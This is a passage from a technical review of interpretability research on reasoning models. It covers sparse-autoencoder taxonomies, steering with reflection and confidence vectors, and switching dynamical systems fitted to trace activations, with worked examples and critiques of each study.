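In the example, if feature 3 has strength z, the squared error for (3, 4) is (5 − z)², so z = 5 gives a perfect copy. Adding a penalty of λz with λ = 1 lowers the best value of z to 4.5.

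Allowing more features can make the approximation worse when their directions overlap. With K = 2, the SAE would describe (4, 1) by features 1 and 3, with strengths 4 and 3.2. The result would be (5.92, 2.56), which is much worse than before, because the sum includes their shared part twice. Strengths of 3.25 and 1.25 would reproduce (4, 1) exactly. Most modern SAEs have separate encoder weights, so training can correct for at least some of this overlap.

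There are also two perfect ways to describe (3, 4), as 5 times d₃ or as 3 times d₁ plus 4 times d₂. The sparsity rule favours the first because it needs only one feature, but that doesn't prove that the model represents the step that way.

### Why a small dictionary sorts sentences into groups

Venhoff and colleagues applied Top-K SAEs to nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They collected traces for 12,102 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law, and split the traces into 430,122 sentences. They averaged the activations of each sentence's tokens into one vector. They did this at six layers of each model and tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 features, in steps of five. At most three features could be active in any sentence.

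These dictionaries are much smaller than usual. Cheng and colleagues, who study single tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model, use 65,536 features and allow 20 to be active. An SAE that large can use a feature for a rare word or a formatting habit, but one with only 15 features has to use each for a difference that affects a great many sentences.

This makes the SAE behave much like k-means. *SplInterp* (2025), a theoretical paper on SAEs, treats k-means as a very simple autoencoder, in which a point's code is the number of its group and its approximation is the group's centre. An SAE generalises this. In the small example, keeping only the strongest feature divides the activations into three groups, but each approximation can lie anywhere along the feature's direction rather than at a fixed centre. With 15 features and three active at a time, there are 455 possible combinations, and the SAE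 approximates each sentence with a mixture of the three directions in its combination. Venhoff and colleagues call this subspace clustering. When they need one label for a position in a trace, they use its strongest feature.

The SAE looks for whatever differences help most in rebuilding the activations, and these could concern the subject of a sentence or its format.

Averaging activations over a sentence should help reduce the influence of individual words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Token Scale*, using ordinary text and a base model with 9 billion parameters. They trained one SAE to rebuild the activation of each token and another to rebuild the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They took 1,000 random features from each SAE and, for each feature, examined ten passages that activated it strongly. A feature counted as high-level if at least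 six of its ten passages shared a concept that a simple rule about wording could not explain. Of the sampled features, 34.8% were high-level in the SAE trained on averages, compared with 17.2% in the one trained on single tokens.

The difference was larger for backtracking. Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to remove cues such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The backtracking feature from the averaged SAE still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while those from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This is good evidence for averaging. But their passages are longer than most sentences and their dictionaries have 65,536 features, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary of 15 features has the same advantage.

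### Naming and scoring the groups

An SAE provides directions but no names. For each feature, Venhoff and colleagues gave a language model, o4-mini, 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same group. The model wrote a title and a description of what the category includes and excludes. GPT-4.1-mini then helped to score each taxonomy in three ways:

- For consistency, it read a category's description and decided which sentences from inside and outside the category belonged to it.
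- For completeness, it rated from 0 to 10 how well sentences fitted the categories to which the SAE had assigned them.
- For independence, it rated the similarity of every pair of categories. The score is the share of pairs with a similarity below half of the maximum.

The consistency score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of sentences accepted by the judge that belong to the category) and recall (the fraction of the category's sentences that the judge accepts). If the judge accepts 8 of 10 sentences from the category and 2 of 10 from outside it, precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is the F1 score.

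The completeness and consistency scores measure less than their names suggest. Completeness depends on how well sentences fit the existing categories, so it detects a missing behaviour only if the sentences that show it fit those categories badly. Consistency may reward shared wording, because the naming prompt asks o4-mini to mention typical phrases. GPT-4.1-mini could use those phrases to recognise a category's sentences, although its own prompt tells it to look at their function.

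Independence has a more serious problem. Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure it with the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The values were near 1 for every dictionary they tried, so the directions were almost parallel, possibly because all the sentence averages have a large part in common and the groups differ only in what remains. Because of this result, they compared the written descriptions instead. The final score shows that o4-mini described the groups differently, but the features may still be close together in the model.

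They averaged the three scores and rescaled them so that each model's worst dictionary got 0 and its best got 1. This is a reasonable way to choose among one model's dictionaries, and they settled on 5 to 15 features. But the rescaled scores can't be used to compare the quality of different models' taxonomies, because every model's scores run from 0 to 1 whatever their original values. They still cite these scores as evidence that taxonomies of RL-trained and distilled models are of similar quality. A later section covers better evidence on whether the groups are real, including retraining with different random seeds and human checks.

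### An RL-trained model and a distilled one

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ-32B) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are well matched for comparison because both started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and both taxonomies come from layer 27 and have 15 categories. The models were trained differently, ORZ-32B through RL and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The left-hand column of this table is only a rough guide, since the categories do not match one to one.

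| Apparent function | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | ORZ-32B (RL) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | Problem Framing; Stating Given Problem Data | Problem Decomposition; Structuring Problem-Solving Steps; Stating Given Information; Specifying Variables and Constants |
| Recalling or explaining knowledge | Memory Retrieval; Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas; Recalling Formulas; Stating Legal Rules | Factual Premise Retrieval; Retrieving Background Knowledge; Recalling Mathematical Formulas; Recalling Legal Doctrines; Concept Elaboration |
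| Calculating and deriving | Computational Step Initiation; Evaluating Expressions; Intermediate Numerical Computations | Performing Calculations; Numeric Calculation Steps; Case-by-Case Evaluation; Deducing Quantitative Relationships |
| Considering possibilities | Proposing Explanations; Enumerating Additional Factors; Inferring Causal Effects | Generating Candidate Answers; Evaluating Options |
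| Concluding | Drawing Conclusions | none |
| Checking and doubting | Verifying Intermediate Results; Expressing Uncertainty | none |

The most interesting difference is in the last row, where ORZ-32B has no equivalent of the distilled model's Verifying Intermediate Results category. Sentence 4 of the invented trace about multiples of 2 and 3 ("Let me check this...") would probably belong to that category in the distilled model. The nearest category in ORZ-32B is Evaluating Options, which covers judgements about a possible answer or interpretation, such as that it seems unlikely. The same difference appears across all nine models. The four distilled models and QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, each have at least one category for pausing, doubting or checking, while the four RL-trained models have none.

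The RL-trained models may still check their work even if the SAE has no separate category for it. With only 10 or 15 features, a behaviour gets its own category only if it is common and distinctive enough. The distilled models often check in very short sentences, such as "That seems right", so the sentence's average activation reflects little else. If an RL-trained model puts a check inside a longer calculation, the SAE may well group the sentence with other calculations.

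RL-trained models sometimes write such sentences too, as the frequent "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later traces shows. The distilled models may simply have learned their teacher's writing style.

No model has a category for dropping one method and trying another, although nearly every handmade list includes backtracking. This fits the ReasonOps finding that models rarely change strategy, at least on the science questions where Lee and colleagues measured it. Sentence 6 of the invented trace changes method, so it would have to go into a category such as Enumerating Additional Factors or Computational Step Initiation.

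Some of the categories clearly reflect subject matter. Seven of the nine taxonomies have a category for legal reasoning, and MMLU-Pro includes many questions about law. Venhoff and colleagues also say their taxonomies lean towards mathematics and often have separate features for numerical calculation. Format seems to matter too. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has two categories for recalling formulas, one whose best example is a definition in words and another whose best example is a bare equation.

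The prompts may also have created a category. For ORZ-32B, Generating Candidate Answers includes sentences that imagine what the options in a multiple-choice question might be. QwQ-32B has a similar category, and its best example mentions that the options are missing. At least some prompts seem to have left out the answer options. These categories might not have appeared if the prompts had included them.

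### RISE: a larger dictionary and labels added later

Zhang and colleagues call their method RISE and use R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for most of their experiments. They collected the model's reasoning traces for 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and split them into steps at line breaks. They ran each trace through the model again and recorded the activation at every line break, using each activation as the vector for a step. The model computes this activation from all the text up to that point, so it can carry information about the step even though a line break has no meaning of its own.

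Their SAE has 2,048 features, and its training penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. They consider 2,048 small, on the grounds that reasoning behaviours are less complex than language as a whole. But the dictionary still has more features than an activation has numbers, so unlike the dictionaries of Venhoff and colleagues, it does not force steps into a few groups. It produces a long list of candidates, from which someone has to pick the relevant ones.

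After training the SAE, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. They then ran the labelled steps through the SAE and noted which features activated most strongly for each label.

GPT-5 labelled each step without the steps before it, so it could not confirm that a step re-examined an earlier one. Its labels agreed with those of two other language models, and with a search for keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", on more than 85% of steps. This shows that the labels are consistent, but they may mostly follow the keywords. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) makes a similar objection to SAE features, which a later section discusses.

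### What the map of features shows

To see how the features relate to each other, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features' directions in two dimensions using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar directions close together. The reflection features clustered in one area, and so did the backtracking features. The features for other steps were spread widely, as expected for a category that contains everything else.

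They also measured the separation at each layer with silhouette scores. Separation was generally better in later layers, though it fell slightly shortly before the end and recovered at the last layer. Reflection and backtracking were much harder to separate from each other than from other steps. This makes sense because a model often finds an error just before it changes its approach, as in sentence 5 of the invented trace.

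Zhang and colleagues rescaled the silhouette scores across layers before reporting them. The scores therefore show which layers separate the behaviours better, but not whether the separation is good at any layer. After rescaling, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 could look the same as a rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

With the same approach, the features most active in steps from traces under 1,000 tokens clustered separately from those most active in steps from traces over 8,000 tokens. The separation was weak in early layers and clearer in the middle and later ones. This suggests that the model's activations are organised partly by response length, but there are simpler explanations. Long traces usually come from harder problems and contain more reflection, and their steps occur later in the text on average. Any of these differences could produce the same clusters.

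### Does the SAE find the true directions?

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to support their method. It supposes that every activation has the form

h = Wa + ε,

where the columns of W are the true directions of the behaviours, a lists their strengths, and ε is a limited amount of noise. At most k strengths in a differ from zero. The theorem also requires an SAE with ReLU and three further conditions:

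- Incoherence: the cosine between any two true directions has an absolute value of at most μ, which is less than 1.
- Sparsity: k is less than c/μ, where c is a constant.
- Separation: every strength that is not zero has an absolute value of at least α, which is greater than 0.

So, with unlimited data, any local optimum of the training (a solution that no small change can improve) recovers the true directions. Only their order and lengths may differ.

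The proof requires α(1 − (2k − 1)μ) > 2σ, where σ is the largest possible noise. In the small example, the most similar directions are d₂ and d₃, whose cosine is 0.8, so μ = 0.8. With one active feature, the left side is 0.2α, and the condition holds if the noise is small enough. With two, the left side is −1.4α, so the condition can't hold. The directions overlap too much, which also spoiled the approximation of (4, 1).

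Zhang and colleagues checked incoherence and sparsity for the directions their SAE had learned, and both held. They could not check the true directions, which are unknown. They argue that the learned ones are a reliable substitute because the SAE rebuilds the activations accurately. This argument is weak, since (3, 4) had two perfect descriptions and at most one could be the true one. They did not test the separation condition, or the more basic assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions.

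The proof also seems incomplete. It treats α as both an upper and a lower limit on the strengths, but the theorem states only the lower limit. Without an upper limit, one very strong behaviour could hide a weak one. The proof shows that wrong sets of directions have a higher loss than the true set, but training can still get stuck on one of them, just as k-means can get stuck on a poor grouping. Even a complete proof would show only that the SAE finds the directions from which activations are built, not that these directions are reasoning behaviours.

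### Steering with the reflection features

Steering provides more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues discarded features that responded strongly to more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection features into a single reflection vector, w. While the model wrote, they changed its activation h at the end of each step:

h′ = h + c·w(w·h)

Setting c = −1 gives the earlier formula for removing a direction, and a positive c strengthens the part of h along w. The formula in their paper has a minus sign before the strength, but the reported counts and their worked example fit a plus sign. They tried five strengths on AIME25, the 30 AIME problems from 2025.

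| Strength c | Part along the reflection vector | Reflection steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Reversed, at half its size | 58.6 |
| −1 | Removed | 73.6 |
| 0 | Unchanged | 90.5 |
| 1 | Doubled | 131.0 |
| 1.5 | Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

The number of reflection steps rises consistently with the vector's strength, which is good evidence that the vector affects how often the model writes them. But removing the vector completely leaves 81% of them, so the model can still reflect without it. The figures are also counts rather than proportions, so some of the rise may come from longer traces. In the worked example, strengthening reflection made the trace longer, and a longer trace can contain more steps of every kind.

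The vectors came from mathematics problems but also worked on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, and on KnowLogic, a test of logic and common sense.

| Steps counted | Unsteered | Behaviour strengthened | Behaviour weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, GPQA-Diamond | 53.2 | 62.8 | 45.4 |
| Backtracking, GPQA-Diamond | 11.8 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| Reflection, KnowLogic | 35.6 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
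| Backtracking, KnowLogic | 5.4 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

The vectors are therefore not specific to mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also report similar effects in Qwen3-8B, a larger model.

The meaning of the vectors is less certain because these interventions take place at the final layer. The model uses that layer's output only to choose the next token, so a change at the end of a step can affect the rest of the trace only by changing the first token of the next step. If the vector makes "Wait" more likely there, the model will probably go on to write a check, because checks usually follow that word in its training data. The results are therefore equally consistent with a vector for reflection and a vector for words that introduce reflection. The same intervention at a middle layer would be more informative, since it could affect later steps without first changing a word.

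It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. A difference-of-means vector computed directly from GPT-5's labels might steer reflection just as well.

### Searching for confidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected features without labels for any behaviour. They looked for features that make the model more certain of its next token, as measured by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p,

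where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Lower entropy means greater certainty.

Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 2,048 features a score, multiplied its direction by the score and added all the results to the activations from the MATH traces. They then adjusted the scores over 1,000 rounds to minimise the entropy. The features with the highest scores lay close together on the map, in an area that partly overlapped with reflection and backtracking. They call the corresponding vector a confidence vector.

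Steering with this vector on AIME25 cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. It reduced reflection more than the reflection vector did at any reported strength. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" became less common at the start of steps, and numbers became more common. The vector also changed both behaviours on GPQA and KnowLogic.

Accuracy on AIME25 fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or from seven correct answers to six. With so few problems, the true effect could be anything from no change to a sizeable loss, so this result doesn't show that the missing reflection steps were useless.

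The name "confidence" also overstates what this vector represents. The experiment used the final layer again, so the entropy measures uncertainty about the first token of the next step. The next word can be certain to be "So" while the answer is still quite uncertain. Greater certainty about the first token unsurprisingly reduces reflection, because the start of a step is where the model either continues or writes "Wait".

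This is still the most promising part of RISE for unsupervised discovery, because it found features that affect reflection without anyone first defining reflection or collecting labelled examples of it. People did choose the goal of low entropy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers by learning a different mixture of the three highest-ranking confidence vectors for each question while the model was answering it. They report accuracy gains of up to 4.66 percentage points and a 13.69% reduction in tokens. Because the mixture changes with each question, this result shows that the vectors are useful controls but doesn't show that greater confidence generally improves reasoning.

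### Features for what a step adds

An activation at the end of a step contains information about the whole trace so far, not only the latest step. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what each step adds. Their encoder and decoder are both small language models. The encoder reads the earlier steps and the current one and produces a vector, which a further layer turns into sparse features. The decoder has to write out the current step from the earlier steps and the features.

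The decoder already has the context, so the features need to contain only what the step adds. For sentence 7 of the invented trace, they would not need to store the number 60, because the decoder can copy it from sentence 1. The loss is the decoder's average error in predicting the step's tokens, plus a penalty on the features' strengths. Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty automatically during training to keep the total strength near a target.

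To test the separation, they had the decoder use the features of a step from one problem in the context of another. LLM judges found almost no trace of the original context in the result, with average independence scores above 4.9 out of 5.

They then trained small networks to predict properties of a step from its features. The table compares two versions of their method, built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with an ordinary token-level SAE whose features they combined over the whole step. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. A perplexity of 4 means the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

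| Property of the step | Simple guess | Token-level SAE | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Logical link to earlier steps, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length, MATH-500 (error) | 33.3 | 30.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| First token, MATH-500 (perplexity) | 75.0 | 18.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

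The most impressive figures, for predicting a step's first token and length, are the least informative because the decoder has to reproduce the step from these features. The features must therefore contain the first token and a good deal about the length. The results for correctness and logic are more interesting, since training did not directly require the features to contain either. However, the token-level SAE predicted correctness slightly better on MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini provided the labels.

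The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a language model can partly judge whether a step is correct after reading it. It does not support their conclusion that language models have at least partial knowledge of this before they write the step, because the encoder reads the finished step. Neither of the two underlying models is a reasoning model. Training has also adapted them to rebuilding steps, so the features may not exist in the original models.

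The features are not especially sparse either. On GSM8K, an average step activated 29% of them in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, or a few hundred features at once. Venhoff and colleagues allow three at once. Having more active features may preserve more detail, but a few hundred are too many to serve as a short description of what the step does.

Yang and colleagues generated 16 answers to each problem and weighted each answer's vote by its predicted correctness. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46.2% with an ordinary majority vote to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama-3.2-1B.

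## Does a trace move through a small number of hidden states?

The methods in the last two sections mostly sort steps one at a time, so they miss the order of the steps. In the invented trace, the model checks a wrong total and then changes its method. If the same check came after the final answer, the reasoning would be quite different, but the number of plans, calculations and checks would be the same. Order seems to matter, since the sequence of ReasonOps operators predicted correct answers better than a count of "wait" did.

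The simplest way to account for the order of steps is to label each step and then count how often one label follows another. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model sorts steps into four categories, and the counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the next label depends only on the current one or the last few. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports similar counts for frontier models and finds that analysis tends to lead to more analysis, and implementation to more implementation.

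Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, did this without labels in three small non-reasoning models. They measured how similar the tokens within a step are to one another in the last layer, summarised each step's similarities as a vector, and sorted the vectors into seven groups with k-means. They then estimated the probability of moving from each group to every other. Steps in the early groups seemed to set up the problem, those in the middle groups to retrieve facts, and those in the late groups to combine results. However, the similarities accumulate over the trace, so the groups may partly reflect a step's position in it.

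All three methods label the steps before using their order. Two steps that look alike therefore get the same label even if different steps follow them. A switching dynamical system instead infers the labels from how one step leads to the next.

### Regimes and their rules

A switching dynamical system assumes that a trace is always in one of a few hidden states, called regimes. The first of its two equations describes how the regime changes:

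P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

Here sₜ is the regime at step t, and Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from regime i to regime j. The second equation describes how the activation changes:

zₜ₊₁ = Aₖzₜ + bₖ + εₜ, where k = sₜ

Here zₜ is the activation at step t, usually compressed to fewer numbers, and εₜ is random noise. Each regime k has its own matrix Aₖ and offset bₖ, which form a linear rule for the next activation. *Generating Narrative Text in a Switching Dynamical System* (2020) had already used this kind of model for stories, with one sentence per time step.

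Suppose an activation is a single number and a trace has two regimes, calculating and checking. The next activation is 1 more than half the current one in the calculating regime, and 1 less than half the current one in the checking regime. Without noise, an activation of 0 is followed by 1 in the first regime and by −1 in the second. K-means would put a calculating step and a checking step in the same group if both had an activation of 0, but a switching model can separate them by the next activation.

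Now suppose that each regime persists with probability 0.8:

| | Next step: calculating | Next step: checking |
|---|---|---|
| Now calculating | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Now checking | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model then stays in a regime for 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average. The table, read as a matrix, has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second one determines how quickly the influence of the starting regime fades. After n steps, the probability of being in the starting regime is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two and about 0.5 after ten. The spectral gap is 1 minus the absolute value of the second eigenvalue, or 0.4 here. With a smaller gap, the influence fades more slowly.

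### Four regimes in older models

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching model to eight language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. They recorded the final-layer activation after each sentence and kept the 40 directions in which the activations varied most, which covered about half of the variance. The data contained about 9,800 traces but only 40,000 sentence-to-sentence moves, roughly four per trace.

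They first tried a single linear rule for all steps, which explained 51% of the variance in the next activation (an R² of 0.51). The errors fell into several clumps, which suggested that one rule was not enough. A model with four regimes reached an R² of 0.68 according to their text, but 0.74 according to their comparison table. In the same table, a model with one regime and the same 40 directions reached 0.58.

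The regimes clearly improve prediction, but what they represent is less clear. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest phases such as decomposing the problem, combining results and getting stuck in a failing loop, but they did not test these names against labelled sentences. Their data also combine several models and benchmarks, so some clumps may reflect those differences instead of phases of reasoning. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics had an R² of 0.73 on that data, 0.65 on a different benchmark with the same language model, and 0.48 on school mathematics with Mistral-7B. Much of the fit was therefore specific to Llama-2-70B.

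In a second experiment, they inserted misinformation into the prompts of two models and tracked how strongly each model endorsed the false claim. Most traces ended near full rejection or full acceptance. A version with three regimes predicted the final outcome with 85 to 88% accuracy, against 52 to 55% for a single linear rule. This behaviour suits a model with regimes because it falls into two clear groups, which may not be true of ordinary reasoning.

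### Comparing base models with reasoning models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses switching models to study what reasoning training changes. It compares four pairs of models. Three pair a base model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth pairs Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems.

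They split each trace into sentences and recorded the activation at each sentence's last token. A small network called CEBRA, which neuroscientists developed for recordings of brain activity, then compressed the activations. Its training is contrastive: the network learns to give similar outputs for neighbouring sentences and different outputs for sentences that are far apart or come from different problems. The loss for one sentence is

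loss = −log [e^(p/τ) / (e^(p/τ) + Σ e^(n/τ))],

where p is its similarity to a neighbour, each n is its similarity to one of the other sentences, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5 and one other sentence, similarities of p = 0.9 and n = 0.1 give a loss of 0.18. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

Harrasse and colleagues fitted the switching model by expectation-maximisation, which resembles k-means but allows for uncertainty and uses the order of the steps. It alternates between two calculations:

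1. Given the current rules, estimate the probability that each sentence belongs to each regime, using the whole trace.
2. Given those probabilities, refit each regime's linear rule, counting a sentence more heavily the more likely it is to belong to that regime. Then update the transition probabilities.

They ran 50 rounds of this for each possible number of regimes. To choose the number, they used the Bayesian information criterion:

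BIC = −2 log L + m log N,

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, m is the number of adjustable values in the model, and N is the number of observations. The lowest BIC wins, so an extra regime has to improve the fit enough to justify its additional values.

### More regimes or longer stays?

The table shows averages over the four datasets, with the base model first in each cell. The effective number of regimes gives less weight to rarely used ones. Persistence is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. Transition distance measures how far the transition probabilities are from uniform switching. For each regime, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities and 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. In the two-regime example, it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

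| Pair | Effective regimes | Persistence | Transition distance | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rises clearly only in Llama-8B. It rises somewhat in the 32-billion-parameter pair and hardly changes in the other two pairs. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on transition distance, which rises in every pair. They take the rise to mean that transitions have become more differentiated.

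However, transition distance adds very little to the two columns before it. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than 1/K, the distance equals the persistence minus 1/K, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the example. With the effective number of regimes as K, this formula reproduces all eight distances in the table to within 0.02. The distance therefore rises consistently for two different reasons. Llama-8B stays in its regimes longer, while the two smaller Qwen models have about twice as many regimes, which lowers 1/K. Neither change is evidence that particular regimes follow one another in a characteristic order, such as checking after calculating.

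The number of regimes is also uncertain. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated data from known hidden states, with features the fitted models did not allow for, such as outliers. BIC tended to select too many states, because the extra ones absorbed these features. When a model is only approximately right, the improvement in fit from an extra regime grows roughly in proportion to the number of sentences, but the BIC penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. BIC may therefore select more regimes for reasoning models simply because their traces are usually longer.

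When Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of regimes at five, persistence was higher in the reasoning model for all 12 combinations of the three smaller pairs and four datasets. This supports their title better than the main table does, but using five regimes may put the base models at a disadvantage. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a switching model with too many regimes can split a real regime into copies that share the same rule. The fit stays the same, but jumps between the copies lower persistence. This could well affect the smaller Qwen base models, for which BIC selected two or three regimes. The fairest comparisons are probably Llama-8B and the 32-billion-parameter pair, where the base and reasoning models have similar numbers of regimes and persistence rises by 0.12 and 0.05, respectively.

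The difference also appears on GSM8K problems that both models of a pair solved, so greater accuracy does not explain it. On these problems, again with five regimes, the average stay rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B. Harrasse and colleagues also retrained the encoder with random sentences from the same trace in place of neighbours, and persistence remained higher in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations. The difference is therefore not just a result of training the encoder to treat neighbouring sentences as similar.

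The choice of layer is harder to defend. The paper recommends middle layers, on the grounds that the last ones mostly reflect next-token prediction, but its main figures for the three smaller pairs come from their final layers. Averages over middle and final layers look much the same, with persistence rising clearly for Llama-8B and hardly at all for the two Qwen pairs.

### What do the regimes correspond to?

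To interpret the regimes, Harrasse and colleagues wrote a list of reasoning stages and had a 7-billion-parameter language model assign one to each sentence of the GSM8K traces. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Llama-8B also had one regime for both, while Qwen-14B had a separate regime for each. Sentences that gave the final answer were concentrated in one regime in each model, but sentences that planned or set up the problem were spread more widely.

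These percentages are the share of all checking sentences that fall in a regime, so a regime with a high percentage may still consist mostly of other sentences. For example, if a trace has 100 sentences, 10 of which are checks, and one regime contains 7 of the checks and 43 other sentences, that regime has 70% of the checks, but only 14% of its sentences are checks. As with GPT-5's labels in RISE, the stage labels may also depend mostly on keywords.

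The regimes also seem broader than single behaviours. With a persistence of 0.8, the invented eight-sentence trace would change regime 1.4 times on average. A regime that lasts this long has to include several kinds of step, so it is closer to the stages that Marjanović and colleagues found by reading DeepSeek-R1's traces than to a behaviour such as verification.

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the regimes stay the same across datasets. They trained the encoder on GSM8K, applied it to the other three datasets, and compared the transition matrices on a scale where 1 means identical. GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro scored at least 0.85 with one another, and MATH-500 matched less well. But the scale is lenient, because two matrices with a persistence of 0.8 in every regime score at least 0.8 even when the regimes follow one another in completely different orders. The regimes' average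 activations are better evidence, since they also matched across the same three datasets, with cosine similarities of at least 0.76.

### Shuffled sentences and swapped rules

Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentence activations within each trace before fitting the switching model, to test whether their order matters. If the regimes were just groups of similar activations, shuffling would not matter much. The table shows the results for GSM8K. The gain is the increase in R² over a single linear rule.

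| Model | Average stay, true order | Average stay, shuffled | Gain, true order | Gain, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.16 | 1.32 | 0.062 | −0.437 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 6.12 | 2.14 | 0.049 | −0.250 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.20 | 1.96 | 0.075 | −0.341 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 7.98 | 3.04 | 0.061 | −0.349 |
| Llama-8B, base | 6.48 | 4.55 | 0.088 | −0.165 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 7.82 | 3.05 | 0.039 | −0.166 |

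Shuffling the steps shortened the average stay in a hidden state and turned every gain into a loss. The difference in average stay between reasoning and base models was also larger when the steps were in their true order, for all 12 combinations of model pair and dataset. This is good evidence that the switching model captures something about the order of the steps.

The gains are small, though, and in all three pairs the base model gains more from switching than the reasoning model does. The same is true on MATH-500. This is surprising if reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes. It may be because the reasoning models' activations are harder to predict. On GSM8K and SVAMP, switching models explained 45 to 65% of the variance in base models, but only 24 to 48% in reasoning models.

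In another test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted linear rules but randomly swapped them between regimes. R² fell in every model and dataset, with larger drops in later layers. They conclude that the regimes are functionally necessary and not arbitrary labels. But the swap changes only the statistical model's predictions, not the language model itself.

R² would also fall if there were no regimes at all. Suppose that the next activation is always the square of the current one, a single smooth rule. For activations between 0 and 2, we can approximate the curve with two straight lines:

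- between 0 and 1, the next activation is z;
- between 1 and 2, it is 3z − 2.

At z = 0.5 the true value is 0.25, and the correct line gives 0.5. If we swap the lines, the prediction becomes −0.5, and the error triples from 0.25 to 0.75. The same happens at z = 1.5. Swapping the lines makes the predictions much worse, even though the two "regimes" are only a convenient way to approximate a curve.

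A switching model can find hidden states in a system that has none. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) fitted a version of the model to the Lorenz system, which follows the same three smooth equations throughout. The model divided the motion into two states, one for each of the two loops the system traces. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that such models can flip back and forth near the border between two regimes, so some of the switches may be artefacts too.

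The shuffling test is therefore more informative than the swap, because it shows that the order of the steps matters. But it does not show that the regimes are discrete, because shuffling the points on a smooth path through activation space would also make the path unpredictable.

### Moving the regimes into a base model

An intervention on the language model could provide stronger evidence. Harrasse and colleagues tried to make base models behave more like their reasoning versions by changing their activations every 20 tokens:

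1. They passed the base model's activation through the reasoning model's encoder and found the nearest regime.
2. They looked up the regime most likely to come next in the reasoning model.
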